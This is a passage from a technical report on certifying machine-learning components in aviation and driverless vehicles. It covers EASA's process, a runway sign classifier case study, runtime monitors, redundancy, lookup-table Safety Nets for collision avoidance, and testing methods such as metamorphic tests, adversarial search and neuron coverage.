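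Before training, the team writes down its choices, including the type of network, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the "loss function", the score that training tries to minimise. A poor loss function is easy to overlook. If it penalises missing a pedestrian no more than reporting one who isn't there, training won't put more weight on avoiding the first error. The team must also show that it can reproduce the training. EASA asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the network could do on new data than on its training data, but admits that for large networks such limits are usually too loose to help.

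Developers use the test set for the first time during verification of learning. They measure the network's overall performance, test it against each requirement, and check how it handles bad weather, inputs from outside the domain, and small disturbances such as sensor noise. If the network fails and they change the data or settings, they may have to collect a new test set.

Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it for deployment on a small one, which may involve storing the weights less precisely. Suppose the bus brakes when the network gives a pedestrian a score above 0.5. Conversion might lower a score of 0.501 to 0.498, and the bus would drive on. EASA therefore has developers return to the training step for any change that alters behaviour, so that the learning tests cover it. Existing rules for aviation software handle much of the remaining work, but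 they don't yet deal properly with graphics processors, whose timing is hard to predict.

During integration, the team tests the network on the target computer, then with sensors and other equipment attached. The team looks for mistakes such as a camera that sends colours in blue-green-red order when the training images used red-green-blue. The network might still find most pedestrians, so a short demonstration would look fine. Finally, the applicant confirms that all earlier checks are complete and correct.

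### Controlling versions of data, code and weights

An update can change a neural network's behaviour without changing its code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists what determines the network's output if training and use are both deterministic: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network and the image it receives. Only the image changes in flight, so developers have to keep exact versions of everything else. EASA adds the validation and test sets and the tools that processed the data.

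Version control tools such as Git can struggle with large collections of images. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built an experimental system to recognise airport signs and used a Git extension that keeps the images on a separate server. Git then tracks only a small text file that refers to the images, so a developer who retrieves an old version of the code can tell which images belonged to it.

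Such records are most useful after somebody finds a mistake. If the bus company learns that a supplier mislabelled 3,000 images, staff can use linked records to list every network trained on those images and every bus that runs one. Otherwise, the company may have to guess which buses are affected or withdraw the whole fleet.

When developers build on a network that somebody else trained, the starting weights are a weak point because the supplier's data shaped them and the developers may never see that data. EASA requires the applicant to assess whether the network suits the new task and conditions. For a ready-made network, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documents for several of the training objectives. If the documents are inadequate, the applicant has to meet those objectives itself, which is hard without the data.

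### Following one requirement through a runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues' sign classifier uses a forward-facing camera to find airport signs and identify their type. A version that only informs pilots needs level D, and the group had already built one. Their 2023 study concerns a level C version, which could trigger a warning or automatic braking if the aircraft were about to cross a holding position without permission. A version that supported fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

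The developers turned the system's operating conditions into written requirements for the data, one of which was that the datasets contain signs in snowy weather. While preparing the images, they tagged the relevant files "SNOW". A tool then linked the tag to the requirement, so that a reviewer could go from the requirement to its 48 images or from an image back to the requirement. The developers checked a sample of the images to see whether they matched their requirements.

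The resulting table covers 552 images and makes some gaps easy to see. The counts for fair weather, rain, snow and fog add up to only 480, so a reviewer would want to know what the weather is in the other 72. Other gaps take some arithmetic. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes

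3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

combinations, so at least 744 of them have no image. Some hardly matter, such as snow in San Diego. EASA's guidance asks developers to evaluate performance across all pairs of parameters. If that means every pair of values, such as snow with dusk, there are 166 pairs, which 552 images could easily cover. A fault that appears only in snow at dusk in Boston could still escape.

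The developers trained two networks of different designs on images from two flight simulators. Different people built the networks, using different programming languages. The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images. That figure combines all weather conditions, so it does not show how the network performed in snow. Simulated snow may also differ from real snow in ways that affect both networks.

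As in any such network, nobody can trace the snow requirement into the weights. To compensate, a separate program compares the two networks' answers and blocks the output if they identify different signs or place the sign in clearly different positions. It scores their agreement on position by dividing the area where the two predicted rectangles overlap by the total area they cover. The developers set the minimum score at 0.32, which kept the system available more than 95% of the time. This minimum is lenient, since two equal rectangles would score one third, and pass, even if one were shifted sideways by half its width. For automatic braking, it would be safer to set the minimum from the position error that the braking function can tolerate and accept the resulting availability.

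Dmitriev and colleagues then reviewed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at D. They judged that they had met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. They justified the other five, including objectives for tracing requirements and measuring test coverage, by the use of two networks and a comparator. This was their own assessment in a case study, and an authority might not have accepted every justification. They also found that EASA's guidance at the time had no objective for checking that test procedures were correct. Issue 02, published the following year, includes one.

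### Why levels B and A are harder

Certification is easier at level D partly because the software standard DO-178C has no objectives at that level for "low-level requirements", the detailed design from which programmers write code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained network as low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace a requirement into the weights and can test the system against its ordinary written requirements.

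The objectives for detailed design apply at level C, and the sign classifier needed its second network to justify not meeting some of them. Aviation rules allow two sufficiently independent components to be developed one level below the function they share, so two level D networks could support a level C function. For a level B function, each network would have to reach level C by itself, which includes the tracing and coverage objectives that the sign classifier needed two networks to address.

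At higher assurance levels, more of the checks require independent reviewers and the acceptable failure rate falls steeply. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* was a level C design with an associated failure probability of one in 10,000 approaches, a far weaker requirement than the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. Developers can also build protection into the design, as in the Safety Nets that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* examines.

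### How AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 differ

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It has six stages: defining the scope of the assurance, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The work is similar to EASA's, but every stage also contributes to a safety case. Developers complete a template argument with their own claims and evidence, using the same diagram notation as Kurd and Kelly.

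AMLAS makes some weaknesses easier to see. Under the W-shaped process, the sign classifier's developers could hand over a table with 48 snow images and an expert's judgement that the number was adequate, whereas AMLAS would require them to state why 48 images support the claim that the system works in snow. But AMLAS leaves it to the developers to decide how much evidence is enough, so they can fill the template with a weak argument. It also covers only the learned component, and somebody still has to connect that component's safety case to the whole vehicle's.

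ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and its companion on hazards that arise without any failure. Developers who follow the specification derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage datasets through a life cycle of their own, and prepare an argument that the result is safe. They also plan how to monitor the AI on the road and respond to problems.

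The specification has no equivalent of the level C limit in the planned aviation standard, so a car maker can apply it to a network that helps control emergency braking, where failure could kill. That is useful for an industry that already sells such systems, but the specification gives no general figure for acceptable performance. The maker has to justify one, usually without a public authority checking each piece of equipment.

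### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's framework is not yet binding. The agency published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), partly to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to publish it in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), but had not done so when Ryan wrote.

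EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers "Level 3" systems, which may operate with the human user far away or absent. Until binding rules exist, EASA can apply parts of the concept paper to an individual project by agreement with the applicant.

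EUROCAE lists the joint committee's industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), in August 2025 the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

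### The objection from iterative training

Developers rarely go through EASA's W-shaped process only once. They train a network, find that it fails in glare, collect more images, change some settings and train again, perhaps hundreds of times. EASA acknowledges this with arrows back to earlier steps. A procedure that requires a signed document at the end of each phase still fits the work badly, since the dataset may change a week after somebody signs the report on it. Developers are tempted to write the documents at the end, when it is too late for them to prevent mistakes.

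As developers iterate, EASA also allows them to narrow the network's domain to conditions where it performs well. For example, they might exclude low sun from the domain of a network that drives a bus. This is reasonable if the bus stops when the sun is low. If it keeps driving, the same failures can still occur, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

Repeated testing causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which misreads 5% of signs, and tries them all on the same 500 test images. The measured error rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

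√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.01,

or about one percentage point. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will on average appear to misread only about 3%. Networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but rarely removes it. The team could report 3% in good faith, although the network it chose is no better than the rest.

To deal with performance requirements that change during development, Nabney and colleagues proposed deriving a minimum performance from the safety argument at the start, then making the specification more precise once a trial has shown what is feasible. Developers may raise the minimum later, but they should not lower it without reopening the safety argument.

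Automation can handle most of the paperwork. EASA recommends borrowing from "MLOps", a set of practices in which software manages versions, prepares data, and builds and tests each network. Every training run can then leave a complete record without anybody writing a report, and people need to closely review only the version they intend to release. The records make mistakes easier to trace, but the pipeline will still apply a bad labelling rule every time it runs.

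Gariel and colleagues propose testing on a "certification dataset" that the developers never use for training. Ideally an independent party would collect it, and at the very least its images should come from separate flights. If a network fails and the developers use the results to improve it, they need new data for the next attempt. That could mean more flights each time, and a company near its launch date will be tempted to reuse the old images.

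A certifier could also give less weight to the development phases and judge mainly the finished network, as Kurd and Kelly wanted and as the FAA's Overarching Properties would allow. Developers could then iterate freely. But most of the evidence about a finished network comes from tests, so keeping the test set untouched during development would matter even more.

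## Which design mechanisms can a certificate rely on?

A good design limits the harm from errors that reviews and tests miss. For example, the driverless bus's laser scanner can still trigger the brakes after the camera network misses a pedestrian, whatever caused the miss. Before a certificate can rely on such a mechanism, somebody has to show that it works when the network fails, and that the two rarely fail together.

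Many of these designs use a runtime monitor, a component that checks a network's inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

The easiest monitor to certify compares measured conditions with the operational design domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for a self-parking car. They traced the conditions that could contribute to hitting a pedestrian, such as fog, poor light and high speed, and gave each a measurable limit. An algorithm then adjusted the limits using simulated drives. The result is a list of readable rules, so a reviewer can spot odd ones. For example, when the sun is above a certain angle, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, but another puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside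 it if rain stays below a limit.

To rely on a monitor that checks whether operating conditions stay within set limits, a certifier needs proof that the sensors measure those conditions correctly and that the network performs well everywhere inside the limits. The monitor fails when the network's performance depends on a condition it doesn't check, such as a smeared lens.

Other monitors compare each input with the training data, or look for unusual values inside the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried all three kinds on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, detail and edges with those of the training images. The third compared values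 near the network's output with values recorded during correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images, under strict scoring of the runway's position. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with a network error | Share of accepted images with a network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
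| Flight conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. This comparison is a little harsh, because the monitors were deliberately simple and the first one should reject a forbidden approach even if the network processes it correctly. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

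They also corrupted the images artificially. With mild random noise, the monitor of image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With a medium blur, like the view through frosted glass, the network's error rate rose to 38.6% and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors.

A network can miss a person in an image that looks ordinary. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a network that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. It found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images that three common detectors of unfamiliar inputs accepted. Their own monitor, trained on examples of the network's failures, compares the network's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects images where the two don't match. At a setting meant to reject 5%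 of the images that the network had handled correctly, the monitor raised the share of people found to 84.5%. The paper's conclusion gives about the same figure for unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches and cartoons, but its results show an average of 34.2% on those images, against 29.1% without a monitor. A monitor trained on known failures may do poorly on kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

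Missed objects are also hard to detect in laser data. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a network that finds road users with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Their monitor uses the network's internal values from four successive frames instead of one, which helped slightly. When set to catch 95% of the frames in which the network missed something, it raised false alarms on 76% of the other frames; when set to catch half, it raised them on 24%. The network's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as one signal among several.

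A certifier should ask how many failures a monitor catches at the false alarm rate the operator can tolerate. *RAPT* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, sets that rate at one false alarm in 200 episodes. Several monitors struggled to catch failures at that limit, even though they distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall.

The test data for a monitor should contain conditions that were absent from the network's training data. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes leaving some combinations of conditions out of training and testing on them afterwards. The bus company could withhold every image of snow at dusk from training while keeping images of snow at noon and of summer dusk. It would then have to decide whether the monitor should reject snow at dusk even if the network handles it well,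 a question Valentin also raises.

### Checking outputs against fixed rules

An output check compares the network's output with a rule, for instance that a pedestrian seen 15 metres ahead can't vanish within a tenth of a second. ECSS (2023), a draft handbook for European space projects, includes a "safety cage" for learned components and distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones. A warning state gives the system time to react before it reaches a catastrophic one.

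The checker is ordinary software, so engineers can trace its requirements to code and certify it by the usual methods. It is harder to show that obeying the rules is enough to prevent the harm. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that checks a driving system's perception network against a written specification. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the network gave no sign of. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. These results are far better than those of the monitors above, though they come from few scenarios. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification, not to the monitor, which helps engineers fix the problem but does not make the misses any less dangerous to pedestrians.

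Output rules also can't catch every omission. If the network never detects a pedestrian, the rule about vanishing pedestrians has nothing to check.

### A simple controller that takes over

In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the bus most of the time while a much simpler one stands by. The simple controller might do nothing except brake. Its code is short enough for engineers to prove how it behaves.

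They also have to prove that it takes over in time. Suppose the bus travels at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), the brakes take half a second to respond, and they then slow the bus by 2 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 2) = 20 metres.

If the software checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the bus can travel another 0.8 metres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over while a stationary obstacle is still at least 20.8 metres away. Engineers must prove that a suitable distance exists for every speed, slope and load in the domain, and that the complex controller can't block the switch.

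The proof applies only when its assumptions are true. On a slippery road, the brakes might slow the bus half as quickly, so it would need 36 metres to stop, and even a correct program would drive it into the obstacle. Engineers can choose a longer distance, but a bus that switches to braking for every parked car within 36 metres would make little progress in a city.

The simple controller also needs the obstacle's position. If it gets this only from the camera network, it will not brake for a pedestrian the network missed. This design therefore protects much better against bad decisions than against bad perception, unless a separate sensor supplies the distance.

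### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Suppose the bus company trains two networks of different designs on the same images, and the bus brakes if either network detects a pedestrian. Each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. As with the camera and the laser scanner, if the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters.

Now suppose that the shared images include few wheelchair users. Two encounters in 1,000 involve a wheelchair user, and each network misses 40% of them. Each misses only two in 10,000 of the other pedestrians. The overall miss rate for each network is still one in 1,000:

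0.002 × 0.4 + 0.998 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.001.

But the probability that both networks miss the same person is

0.002 × 0.4² + 0.998 × 0.0002² ≈ 0.00032,

or 320 in a million. The second network prevents about two thirds of the misses, where independence would predict 99.9%. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the networks' misses as independent within each group of pedestrians.

The correlation between the two networks' misses in this example is about 0.32. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports that training image-recognition networks specifically to fail on different inputs lowered the correlation to just under 0.3, and that statistical tests still rejected independence. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.3 means that the pair fails about 30% as often as one network alone, however good the networks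 are.

Using different programmers or programming languages doesn't prevent versions of a program from failing on the same inputs. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of one program. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. These shared failures occurred even among versions written by different agents and in different languages. The developers of the runway sign classifier also relied on separate people and languages, so their two networks may be less independent than you would expect from the design.

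*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much of the improvement expected from independent failures a redundant system achieves. The two bus networks would score 68% on this measure, even though they fail together 320 times as often as independence predicts. A certifier should use the measure alongside absolute reliability, as the paper does. What the developers count also matters. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) assesses groups of detectors object by object, which is more informative than counting bad images because two detectors that both get an image wrong may have missed different people.

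Sensors that work on different principles usually give better protection than two networks that share one camera. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how this protection can fail. Software may freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Bad weather may also coincide with a worn or slightly displaced sensor and produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

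The usual calculations can hide these shared causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) points out that fault tree analysis, a standard way to work out how component failures lead to an accident, assumes that the basic events are independent. The paper instead proposes a diagram of causes and probabilities in which one event, such as heavy rain, can affect both sensors. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can often keep hardware and software faults from spreading between components, but using different sensors reduces the shared causes of limited performance without eliminating them.

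### Falling back to a safe state

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe response. A fail-safe system can switch to a harmless state, as a bus can by stopping at the kerb. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure because it can't safely stop. For example, an aircraft that loses its landing guidance can climb away and try again, but only if a pilot or an automatic system can still fly it.

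Engineers have to prove that the system can reach the safe state from anywhere in its domain, using only the parts that still work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a vehicle that detects a steering failure and uses its brakes to stop. This may work well on a straight road, but on a bend the vehicle could leave its lane before it stops, and ice could affect the steering and the brakes together. The safe state must also stay safe for long enough, which rules out stopping on a level crossing.

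False alarms make the fallback a danger, since passengers can fall and the car behind may not stop in time. A monitor that checks twice a second and raises false alarms on 24% of good frames would interrupt the bus about once every two seconds. At one false alarm in 200 trips, a bus that makes 40 trips a day would stop about once every five days. Staff will be tempted to make an annoying monitor less sensitive, and the bus would then no longer match the design the certifier approved.

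### Safety Nets for aircraft collision avoidance

For a few problems, a design can guarantee that a network's mistakes never reach the output. Collision avoidance with ACAS X, a new generation of aircraft systems, is nearly such a problem. Engineers calculate a score in advance for each possible instruction in each situation, and the system issues the instruction with the highest score. The tables of scores need at least 4 GiB of memory even after heavy reduction, while the latest versions of one GE Aerospace flight computer have 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the tables in much less space, but it will get some situations wrong.

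In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combined networks with lookup tables for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. One version tells pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on every situation in the decision table.
2. Run the network on every situation again and compare its answers with the table.
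3. Store each situation that the network gets wrong, together with the right answer, in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest situation in the grid and search the lookup table first. Use the network only if the situation isn't there.

The grid contains every input the network will ever receive, so the network is meant to memorise it and can be tested on its training data, which would normally be a mistake.

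The horizontal version describes a situation by the other aircraft's distance (32 values), bearing (41) and relative heading (41), which makes 53,792 grid points. It has a separate network for each combination of time to closest approach (eight values) and previous instruction (five). The vertical version uses relative altitude (65 values), the two aircraft's vertical speeds (39 each) and time to closest approach (41), with one network for each of nine previous instructions.

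| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Wrong answers to store, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both versions answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs an answer only once a second. Neither version gives a wrong answer anywhere on the grid, even if the network is poor, because a poor network only makes the lookup table larger. The applicant can therefore meet several of EASA's verification objectives without a statistical argument.

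The horizontal Safety Net is about 860 times smaller than a 4 GiB ACAS X table and the vertical one about 18 times smaller, but the study compressed much smaller tables. Since the Safety Nets keep only the best instruction and discard the scores, the fair comparison is with a plain list of best instructions. At one byte per grid point, that list would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact lookup table would shrink the vertical version to about 20 MiB. A plain list for the vertical version at half a byte per point, enough for nine instructions, would take about 17 MiB.

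The study therefore demonstrates the guarantee, but does not yet show a saving on the tables it used. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and each network has 53,792 grid points. Compression would matter more for the real system, because the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots and would need about 1.2 billion grid points. Nobody has shown what share of those 1.2 billion points the networks would get right.

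The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has a bearing every nine degrees, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 9,000 feet, that is about 700 feet sideways, more than the 500 feet of horizontal separation commonly used to define a near mid-air collision. The original tables handle positions between grid points by blending the scores of neighbouring points. A Safety Net can't do this because it doesn't keep the scores.

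An earlier version, described by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, did cover the space between grid points. It divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes whose corners were points in the table. Formal verification tools, which prove statements about a network mathematically, then checked whether the network could give only the instructions found at a box's corners everywhere in that box. Where the tools could not prove this, the system stored the box and used the table instead. This is a stronger guarantee for flight, where measurements rarely fall exactly on a grid point, although the network may still choose among the corners' instructions when they differ. The proof took days of computing and covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time variable. The newer version covers all the time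 values and runs the network on each grid point, but does not cover the space between them.

Both versions treat the decision table as correct. If the engineers who calculated it assumed that pilots respond faster than they really do, the Safety Net will reproduce the resulting bad advice exactly.

The method also needs a complete list of situations and right answers, which doesn't exist for a camera. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels, more than 10^30, and nobody has a table that gives the pedestrian's position in each. A lookup table for the bus's camera could contain only mistakes that somebody had already found.

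## How does testing find latent errors?

To find a latent error, testers need an input that triggers it and a way to recognise that the output is wrong. Both are harder to get for a neural network than for ordinary software. A network that processes camera images, for example, could receive far more images than anyone could test, and nobody has recorded the correct output for most of them. Testers have several methods for dealing with these problems, but none can find every error.

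### Tests derived from requirements

The tester takes a written requirement, such as "detect any pedestrian within 30 metres in rain", and collects images that meet its conditions. People label the pedestrians and the team sets a pass mark before anyone runs the network. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide to assuring learned components, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario and for test data that was not used during learning.

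The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the driverless bus company records video at ten frames a second and sorts the frames into training and test sets at random, most test images will have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. A network could then pass the test largely by memorising training images. The company can avoid this by assigning each whole drive to one set or the other.

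Tests based on requirements miss whatever the requirements leave out. In an earlier example, the bus's camera network missed 40% of wheelchair users but only two in 10,000 of the other pedestrians. A test with 5,000 pedestrians, ten of them wheelchair users, would produce about five misses, four of them wheelchair users. That overall miss rate of 0.1% would pass if the limit were 0.2%. Testers would see the problem only if they broke the results down by group, and they have little reason to do that if no requirement mentions wheelchairs.

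### Checks of data and labels

Staff can check the data for mistakes before using it to train the network. They can search for duplicates, count the images for each condition and ask a second team to relabel a random sample. To find suspicious labels, they can also divide the images into five parts, train a network on four and use it to label the fifth, then repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. Staff then review the images whose label differs from the prediction.

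Reviewing the labels that differ from the networks' predictions, instead of a random sample, can save a lot of work. Suppose 500 of 100,000 labels are wrong. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. If the networks' predictions differ from 2,000 labels and 400 of those labels are wrong, reviewing those 2,000 finds 400 errors.

The method works best on scattered labelling mistakes. Like double labelling, it misses a mistake in the labelling instructions, because all five networks learn that mistake from the labels. To catch that kind of mistake, the company would do better to show a second team the bus's safety requirements, but not the labelling instructions, and ask how the bus should treat each person.

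### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. If the tester mirrors a street scene, the network should find the same pedestrians in mirrored positions, and if the tester darkens the scene slightly, their positions shouldn't change. The tester runs the network on both versions and investigates any pair of outputs that doesn't match as expected. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for the original image, so the bus company could run such tests on every frame its buses record without labelling any of them.

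A metamorphic rule has to be valid for the input. A mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right", so a network that gives the same answer for both signs is wrong. *HOMRS* (2021), a method for selecting these rules for neural networks, includes a validity constraint for this reason.

Metamorphic tests can't detect mistakes that are the same in both versions of an input. For example, a network passes if it misses a wheelchair user in both an image and its mirror image.

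### Searching for inputs that fail

Testers can search for inputs that cause errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. A simple search changes existing images at random. *TensorFuzz* (2018) introduced coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks. This more selective search keeps the changed inputs that produce new behaviour inside the network and changes them further.

Gradient methods are more direct. During training, developers calculate how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. They can use the same mathematics to calculate how each pixel should change to increase the error. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a slightly altered image and takes many small steps in that direction, keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit. Images altered to cause a mistake are called adversarial examples. The change can be tiny. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When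 to Trust AI* describes a case in which turning a single pixel green made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage-guided search with gradient methods on nine models and four datasets. Gradient methods found more failures, but retraining the networks on those failures did not fix the ones that coverage-guided search had found. A team that uses only gradient methods will therefore leave some errors in place.

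If a search finds no failing inputs, that is only weak evidence that none exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a set of 60 questions, some of which have failing inputs that projected gradient descent (PGD) has trouble finding. A deliberately simple tool that relies on PGD for its search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45, more than any other tool.

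Images with small pixel changes are also a narrow class of inputs. A network may handle all of them correctly and still fail to detect a person carrying a large umbrella.

### Simulated scenarios

A simulation can show what happens when the bus acts on the network's output and so changes what the camera sees next, which tests on single images can't. The tester might simulate a child stepping out from behind a parked van, then vary the bus's speed, the light and the distance at which the child appears. After each run, the software records how close the bus came to the child.

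A tester still has to work out what caused each collision. The bus in the earlier stopping calculation needs 20 metres to stop from 8 metres per second. If the child appears 15 metres ahead, the bus will hit the child even with perfect perception, so the error is in the choice of speed. If the child appears 30 metres ahead and the bus still doesn't stop in time, the tester should look at the network and the software that uses its output.

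Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) recommended simulated test cases in *Safely Entering the Deep*, after a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts. One reason was that source code review does not carry over to deep networks. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. A bus could pass a million simulated runs on streets without manhole covers and then brake hard at a real one. Repeating some of the runs on a test track shows whether the simulator predicted those runs accurately.

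### Fault injection

The tester breaks something on purpose and checks whether the system detects the fault and responds safely. The tester might freeze the camera image, disconnect the laser scanner or delay its data by 200 milliseconds. If the bus is travelling at 8 metres per second, every stationary obstacle ahead is then 1.6 metres closer than the delayed data shows.

Injecting memory faults is also useful because their effects vary enormously. For a weight of 0.5 stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which probably makes the network's output useless, but a simple range check on the weights would catch this fault.

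Fault injection is a good way to test the monitors and fallbacks that a certificate relies on. It reveals little about errors that exist while every part is working, such as a wrong label, and it covers only the faults that someone has thought to list.

### Tests of the code around the network

The usual software testing methods can find latent errors. One is to test just inside and just outside every limit. A programmer who enters 327.67 metres and then 327.68 metres will find within seconds that the bus's distance value overflows, without needing a test yard.

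Another test runs the same raw image through the code that prepared the training images and the code on the bus. Both should produce exactly the same numbers, so a difference in colour order or cropping shows up at once. These tests can't detect errors in the weights or in a specification that the code follows correctly.

### Does covering more neurons find more faults?

In 2017 the developers of a tool called DeepXplore proposed an equivalent of code coverage for networks. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and

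neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons.

If 900 of 1,000 neurons have exceeded the threshold at least once, coverage is 90%. One of the finer measures that followed divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many the tests have reached. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists more than fifteen such measures.

The original coverage measure is too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that there were still failures left to find. According to *NPC* (2022), it is also unclear whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision. Finer measures are harder to satisfy, but they may require a huge number of inputs.

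Most experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults have been discouraging. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises several. Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network got wrong. Dong and colleagues studied 100 networks and found that high coverage was not associated with robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that a search produced fewer failing inputs when it was also designed to raise coverage. Yang and colleagues retrained networks on tests that had raised coverage and on tests that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the results.

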